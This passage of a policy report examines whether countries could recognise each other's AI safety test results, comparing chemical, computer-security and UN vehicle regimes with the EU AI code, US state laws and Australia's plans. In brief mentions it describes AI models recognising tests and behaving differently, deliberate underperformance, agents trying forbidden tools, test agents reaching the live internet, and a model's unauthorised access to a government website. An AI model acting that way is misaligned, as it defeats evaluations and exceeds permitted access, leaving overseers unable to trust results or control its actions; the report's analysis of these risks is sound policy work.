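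*IEC 15408* mentions the further criticisms that nobody controls how manufacturers produce a product after certification and that the arrangement has no permanent staff to monitor whether participants comply. The OECD's chemical programme, by contrast, spends about €4.5 million a year on its secretariat.

Updates would cause the same problem for an AI certificate, only more often. Security evaluators partly deal with it by examining both the product and how its manufacturer finds and repairs flaws. AI testers could similarly check how a developer decides which tests to repeat after an update.

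### Vehicles: two agreements in one forum

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is a UN body that meets in Geneva three times a year. Any UN member can take part, manufacturers and other organisations can advise, and the public can watch. Six working parties of experts prepare the rules. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, describes two main agreements on new vehicles in its 2019 guide, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*. The agreements reflect two ways of controlling which vehicles are allowed on the road.

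In Europe and Japan, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before anybody can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the rules, and the government can check afterwards.

Under the 1958 Agreement, if the Dutch authority approves a headlamp under a UN regulation, Japan has to accept the approval as long as Japan also applies that regulation. In 2019 the agreement had 56 parties, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Nigeria, and 149 regulations. Each party chooses which regulations to apply and can stop applying one after a year's notice. An authority that grants approvals must be technically competent, and it must make sure that the factory's products continue to match what it approved. A shared database holds about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle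 rules. Since 2018 the parties have also been able to recognise approval of an entire car instead of one part at a time.

A new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes. The parties then have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. A single country therefore cannot block a regulation, but it does not have to apply one it dislikes.

The 1998 Agreement sets common technical rules but does not require parties to recognize each other's approvals. This allowed the United States, China, Canada and India to join, none of which belongs to the 1958 Agreement. The 1998 Agreement had 38 parties in 2018. One vote against a proposed rule blocks it, but an abstention does not. A party that votes for a rule must begin its national procedure for adopting it, but may ultimately decide not to adopt it. A rule may also include a less strict level for developing countries, which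 can move to the stricter level later.

Progress under the 1998 Agreement has been slow. It took effect in August 2000, and its members adopted rule number 26 in June 2026, an average of about one rule a year.

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Approval from one EU country had been enough to sell these cars in all the others. This happened under EU law, but the 1958 Agreement works on the same principle, so one authority's mistake can affect every country that accepts its approvals. AI models that recognise a test and behave differently during it could cause the same problem, even if nobody programmed them to do so.

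Mutual recognition can also tempt a manufacturer to look for a lenient authority. Suppose each of 20 authorities has a 2% chance of approving a dangerous product by mistake, independently of the others. If the manufacturer can apply to each in turn until one approves the product, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Authorities therefore have to tell each other about refusals as well as approvals.

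### The 2026 rules for automated driving

In June 2026 WP.29 adopted its first global rules for self-driving cars, after about ten years of work. These rules are the closest precedent for a standard for testing advanced AI, because the product is a complex AI system, its makers keep updating it, and no test can cover every situation it will meet.

The forum wrote the same technical requirements into two documents, one for each agreement. China and the United States co-chaired the drafting group with Canada, Japan, the UK and the European Commission. In the two years before the vote, the group held 11 hybrid meetings and 24 fully online ones.

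On 24 June the members of the 1998 Agreement established the global technical regulation by consensus. According to the official record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), 12 parties voted in favour, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

The version under the 1958 Agreement, Regulation No. 185, is taking longer. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) shows that it was still a draft on 30 July, when the six-month objection period began, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) forecast that the new rules would take effect in about a month. If the agreement still has 56 parties, 12 objections would stop the regulation.

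The rules require manufacturers to:

- run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life
- test in simulations, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible
- submit a safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- record safety data in the vehicle, and monitor and report how it performs after release.

UN News reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. But the rules set no single score a car must reach, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

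Testing alone would not be enough. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer would have to drive it about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and perhaps start again after a major software update. Simulations can cover the distance cheaply, but their results are useful only if the simulated roads resemble real ones, so the authority has to assess the simulator as well as the car.

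Monitoring after release can use near-misses, which are more common than crashes. The European Commission has studied possible warning signs in American driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One sign, the distance to the vehicle in front, would rank a crash as more dangerous than an example of normal driving about 88% of the time. AI developers could look for similar signs in agents' logs, such as attempts to use a forbidden tool.

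### Can countries recognise each other's judgements?

A safety case is harder to recognise across borders than a brake test. Authorities in two countries will usually agree on whether a car stopped within 40 metres, but they may disagree on whether a manufacturer has made a convincing argument that its car is as safe as a competent driver. Manufacturers also do not all have to use the same comparison. A British proposal for the guidance on the rules would let some model a reference driver and others describe how a good driver behaves.

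A European Commission expert raised this problem in an earlier discussion of cybersecurity rules, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, and said that mutual recognition made pass/fail criteria important even for audits. The automated driving rules do not fully solve it, because they leave gaps that two authorities could fill differently. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

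The forum is trying to get authorities to apply the rules more consistently. It has prepared guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to ask for, which went to its November session. In October it began holding workshops where experts can compare how they apply the rules. The drafting group has listed the mutual recognition provisions for later review. Authorities won't start issuing approvals until 2027 or later, so nobody can know yet how well recognition works.

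Some of the remaining questions also arise in AI testing. Japan has asked the group to consider cars in which a single AI model handles everything from detecting the road to steering. Investigators may be unable to explain or reproduce such a model's mistakes. The UK has examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier would not need a new assessment for every vehicle. But dividing the requirements between the supplier and the carmaker is difficult, and it might be unclear who was legally responsible after a crash. The same difficulty arises when one company makes an AI model and a bank builds a chatbot with it.

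Even a basic definition can take longer than expected to settle. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the decision until after the vote.

The United States and China are likely to apply the common text differently. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, says that each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of the rule into its own system, and to explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They will cover cars in which a person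 must be ready to take over (Level 3) and cars that need no such person within set limits (Level 4).

A manufacturer will therefore still face different legal procedures in Europe, America and China, but it should be able to reuse much of its safety case and many of its test results. This is evidence that the United States and China can agree on what an AI developer has to show, even in a year when their leaders could not define "minimum guardrails". It is weaker evidence that either country would accept the other's verdict, since the 1998 Agreement does not require this.

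### The three systems compared

| | Chemicals | Computer security | Vehicles, 1958 Agreement | Vehicles, 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a country must accept | Test data | Certificates, within limits | Approvals under regulations it applies | Nothing |
| Members | OECD countries and seven others | 36 participants in 2025 | 56 parties in 2019; not the US or China | 38 parties in 2018, including the US and China |
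| Who checks the testers | National inspectors, whose work foreign inspectors review every ten years | National certification bodies, which other participants assess | The authority that grants the approval | Each country under its own law |
| Measured result | About €309.5 million saved a year, by the OECD's estimate | No comparable estimate | About 153,300 approvals in the shared database | About one rule a year |
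| Main weakness | Large producers such as China are outside | Slow and costly evaluations of products that soon change | One authority's mistake spreads to the others | Countries can adopt different versions of a rule |

The more an agreement requires countries to accept, the harder it seems to be to include everyone. The United States and China both belong to the vehicle agreement that requires no recognition, but not to the one that requires it. In computer security, participants could keep their arrangement large only by recognising less. This pattern comes from only three fields, and their different legal traditions explain part of it.

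### Which conditions does AI testing meet?

The three systems suggest seven conditions for mutual recognition. The last column gives a rough judgement of where AI testing stood in December 2026.

| Condition | Example from another field | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| A method precise enough for different laboratories to get the same result | OECD Test Guidelines | Partly met for automated benchmarks, hardly at all for red teaming |
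| Independent inspection of laboratories | GLP inspections | No scheme shared by the Network's members |
| Checks on the inspectors | Foreign inspectors' visits every ten years | Not met |
| The product on sale is the one that the laboratory tested | Checks on vehicle factories | Met for an unaltered open-weight model, difficult for models that developers host and update |
| A duty to accept valid results | The 1981 OECD decision | Not met |
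| Freedom to draw different conclusions from the same results | A pesticide legal in one country and banned in another | Met |
| A way to report and correct mistakes | Companies' reports of rejected studies | Only informal |

AI testing fully meets only one of these conditions, and it does so mainly because no country has promised anything. A general agreement to recognise AI safety certificates would therefore be premature. If the Network's members had recognised each other's scores in the first joint exercise, they would have had to accept mathematics scores for the same model that were more than six points apart as equally valid.

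A narrow agreement on data looks more realistic. The members could start with a few automated benchmarks and with open-weight models, because every laboratory can check that it has the same model files. A laboratory in Portugal, for example, would test a model by an agreed protocol and send the complete record to Japan. The Japanese government would accept the scores without repeating the test, then make its own decision about the model. The agreement would still work if the two countries disagreed about how much chemistry information a public model should provide, just as the chemical system still works when countries disagree about pesticides.

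Institutes could probably meet the inspection condition next, without waiting for better science. The Network's guidance already recommends much of GLP in some form, such as writing the plan first, recording the settings and keeping the logs, but nobody from outside visits to check. Two institutes could inspect a third, choose one of its completed tests at random and try to reconstruct the result from the records. They could also examine its sandbox while there, a check that would have been useful before the British agents reached the live internet.

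Countries without their own testers could join as Cyprus joined the Common Criteria, by accepting results first and perhaps producing them later. The agreement could give them some influence by reserving places for them on the inspection teams. Checking a tester's records requires training but not a large computing budget.

Models that only their developers can run would have to wait for a rule on how long a test result stays valid. If a result expired with every update, it might expire before the report was finished. If short repeat tests determined whether a result was still valid, someone outside the company would have to run them, and the developer would have to disclose every update, including those it considered too small to matter.

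## What would make developers and governments follow the standards?

A careful test costs money and can delay a release, so many developers will skip it unless something depends on the result. Standards bodies can rarely attach consequences to a test, but legislatures, customers, insurers and courts can. By late 2026, several governments had made or announced rules on testing frontier models, though none had publicly named a particular test method.

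### How a voluntary standard gains force

The strongest way to get a standard followed is to cite it in law. The law can make the standard compulsory, or it can leave it voluntary and give an advantage to those who follow it, as the EU does with harmonised standards. A law that cites one edition can keep an outdated test in use. If it cites "the latest edition" instead, the standards body can in effect change the law without a vote, which many legislators would dislike.

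Governments can also encourage use of the standards through what they buy. American agencies, for example, have had to buy independently evaluated security products for their national security systems since 2002. A tax office buying a chatbot could ask for a test report that follows the Network's guidance. This condition would bind only companies that wanted the contract, but a developer that had paid for the report could show it to other customers.

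Private customers can write a standard into their contracts, so that a bank, for example, could sue a developer that failed to follow it. A cloud company that sells models from many developers could impose the same requirement on all of them. Contracts work best for ordinary failures such as leaked account data. A bank has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, because other people would bear most of the harm.

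Insurers could reward testing with lower premiums. Suppose an insurer expects 2% of hospitals with an untested chatbot to make a $10 million claim each year, but only 1% of those whose chatbot has passed a certain test. The expected cost per hospital falls from $200,000 to $100,000, so the insurer can offer a discount that more than covers a $40,000 test. But the insurer needs evidence that the test predicts claims, and little such evidence exists for AI evaluations. A flaw in a popular model could also affect hundreds of hospitals on the same day, which makes the risk hard to insure.

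Courts may consult standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Following an industry's usual practice helps a defendant but is not always enough. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies provided radios at the time. A developer might also be liable for ignoring an obvious danger that its industry's standard left out.

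Trade rules put pressure on governments. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. In 2002 Peru won a case under this rule against the EU, which allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines". A voluntary international food standard let other species use the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines", and the EU had to change its regulation.

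The agreement would help AI standards less. It covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. The agreement also defines an international body as one open to at least all WTO members. ISO and IEC probably qualify. The Network, which has ten members, probably doesn't, and SAFA, the body that three American companies are planning, probably wouldn't either. A small working group that wanted its methods to count in a trade dispute would have to pass them on to a more open organisation.

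### The EU sets conditions for the tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply, though companies may choose another. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

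The code names no testing standard. Developers choose their own tests, which must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code agree to:

- use "state of the art" evaluations, which go beyond what developers generally accept as best practice
- make the results accurate, relevant outside the laboratory and reproducible
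- work as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the relevant attackers would, and guard against a model that does worse on purpose
- give testers enough time, usually at least 20 business days, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards
- include open-ended testing, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Qualified testers are scarce, but a company could abuse this exception by asking for experience that hardly anyone has.

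Before release, the developer sends the EU AI Office a report with all the relevant results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random selection stops the company from choosing the most flattering examples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but five reveal little about rare faults. If 5% of the transcripts contain a fault, there is about a 77% chance that none of the five samples contains it.

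The developer also defines the levels of risk and explains which it considers acceptable, so two companies could produce equally good evidence and judge it against different thresholds.

A working group could still influence how developers apply the code, because they may rely on international standards that cover its provisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere.

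### Three American states rely on the developer's own method

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework that describes how they use national and international standards, how they decide whether a model could be dangerous and how they use outside testers. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement.

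A developer could presumably write that it had considered the international standards and adopted none. But it has to follow the framework it publishes. Civil penalties can reach $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. Anthropic supported the law partly because it lets developers choose how to implement safety measures. This freedom lets companies replace outdated tests quickly but makes their results hard to compare.

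New York's amended RAISE Act and the new Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois use much the same template, but that neither California nor New York requires an audit. New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in these states, which in practice means every major developer.

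In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

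Financial audits follow generally accepted standards, but nobody has yet settled what an audit of frontier AI safety should involve. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, said that developers could hire one of the Big Four accounting firms, or possibly research organisations such as METR. An accounting firm might check that a developer had run every test it promised, while METR, auditing the same developer, might assess whether those tests could detect the danger.

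This gives a working group a deadline. If it published an audit method by mid-2027, auditors could practise using it before Illinois required audits. A new SC 42 project would probably finish too late, but the Network could write guidance in time.

A federal standard could also replace some state requirements. All three states allow developers to comply through an equivalent federal standard, though California allows this only for incident reporting. In Illinois, the federal standard would have to require audits at least as strict as the state's own.

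### Washington keeps its tests secret, and Australia has yet to choose

The US government's main rules on testing before release are voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House prepared a framework for assessing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies are invited but not required to take part. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, it did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date. In early November, the White House was still refusing to release information about the framework.

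Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework names a standard, and laboratories in other countries cannot repeat its tests. Although the framework is described as voluntary, companies may feel pressure to accept it because the government used export controls in June to freeze Anthropic's best models.

On 10 November, Australia announced its plan to regulate frontier AI developers, in response to an OpenAI model's unauthorised access to a government Medicare website. Developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, permit independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and comply with standards as they change, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that a new regulator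 would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties. The government has not announced the size of the penalties or a date for introducing the bill.

According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the duties belong to a wider package called the Australian AI Standards, and a new Office of AI will coordinate the package's design. The package may set legal duties without citing any technical test method. But Australia belongs to the Network, and its industry department already recommends the Network's guidance, so Australia could easily cite that guidance.

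A government review of the Medicare incident also recommended a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. The government accepted all the review's recommendations, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). If the offence becomes law, courts will have to decide which steps are reasonable, and they may use a testing standard to do so.

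| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Testing standard named? | Who chooses the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | No, but the code sets conditions for quality | The developer and outside evaluators |
| California | In force | No; developers describe how they use standards | The developer |
| New York | Starts in January 2027 | No | The developer |
| Illinois | Starts in January 2027; audits from January 2028 | No; auditors follow unspecified auditing standards | The developer |
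| US federal framework | Voluntary | Unknown | Apparently the government |
| Australian plan | Not yet law | Not yet | Undecided |

### One model in three markets

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion releases a chatbot model in the EU, California and Australia in 2027, and Australia has by then passed its plan unchanged. The company used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, which is above both California's threshold and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ (DLA Piper, 2025). A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the EU's rules for the most capable models but not under California's law.

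| Work | EU | California | Australia, as planned | Can the company do it once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | State of the art | The developer's own method | Not specified | Yes, if the tests meet the EU's conditions |
| Test for harmful manipulation | Required | Not a listed catastrophic risk | Not specified | Yes, mainly for the EU |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Developer reports how far outsiders took part | Developer must permit it | Only if Australia accepts the European evaluation |
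| Tests of filters, tools and languages | Depend on the product | Depend on the product | Depend on the product | Only where the products are the same |
| Report on the results | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public summary | Published framework; other reports undecided | No, but the same records can support each report |

The company can probably run its main capability tests once, because the EU's conditions are the strictest of the three and California accepts the developer's own method. It should keep complete records in case the Australian regulator asks for more.

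Outside evaluation could cause the most duplication. If European evaluators take 20 business days and Australia then requires its own evaluation of the same length, the work takes eight weeks instead of four. Two teams could work at the same time, but the company would need more staff and computing power to support them. It would be simpler to include an Australian evaluator in the European team.

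The company would have to repeat some tests if its products differed. For example, connecting the Australian version to local payment services could make the chatbot easier to use for fraud, but it would not change the model's answers about toxins.

Updating the model between its European and Australian releases would create another problem. Under the EU's code, the updated model can count as "similarly safe or safer" only if it does not score higher than the earlier one on any relevant light benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor improvements that do not raise the risk. There must also be no new risk scenario or other known reason for concern.

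The code does not define "negligible". Suppose the two versions are equally capable and the company compares them on ten independent benchmarks. With no margin for error, the new version would score no higher than the old one on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. With a margin of two standard errors of the difference between scores, it would stay within the margin on all ten about 79% of the time. A wide margin would also let through some models that were more capable, so a working group could help by publishing a rule for the margin and the number of questions.

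### When a standard becomes a shield

Rewarding developers for passing a test also gives them a reason to choose an easy one. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of five respectable tests, independently of the others, a developer that runs all five and publishes only the best result has about an 83% chance of reporting a pass. It can then tell customers, and perhaps a court, that its model met a recognised standard.

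The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the audit law, shows how strong the liability shield could become. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol. The developer would write the protocol itself, and the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, regardless of the results.

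Some legal protection may be justified. A company that gets no credit for following a standard has less reason to adopt it, and one that expects lawyers to use every bad result against it may run fewer tests. But the Illinois bill would protect a developer that chose its tests carelessly, and the victims would bear the losses.

An independent audit makes it harder to hide failed tests. However, the audit that Illinois will require from 2028 checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. A developer that promised an easy test and ran it might therefore get a clean report. The developer also hires the auditor, as bond issuers hired the credit-rating agencies, although the law requires screening for conflicts of interest. The EU's code deals with selective reporting more directly by requiring developers to send the AI Office all relevant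 results.

Regular revision stops developers from relying on a test that has become too easy. The EU's "state of the art" requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the code. But a company that finishes its tests in March can't be sure that the AI Office will still accept the method in June. A regularly revised list of approved tests would reduce this uncertainty, provided companies could finish any test they had started under the previous list.

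Developers could also have a duty to test beyond the standard. The EU's code already requires open-ended testing before release. After release, developers must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission, and in most cases they may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A company that signs and follows the code could still be found in breach of the AI Act, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

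A duty to look for unexpected dangers is hard to enforce because finding nothing proves little, as with red teaming. A standard could require, for example, 200 hours of testing by people who did not build the model, and a record of what they tried.

Legislators could then offer developers limited protection from liability. Following the standard would count as evidence of reasonable care, but a victim could overcome that evidence by showing that the developer knew, or should have known, about a danger the test missed. The protection would apply only while that edition of the standard was current, and only to the risks tested. For example, a developer whose model had passed a cybersecurity test would get no protection if the model helped someone make a biological weapon.
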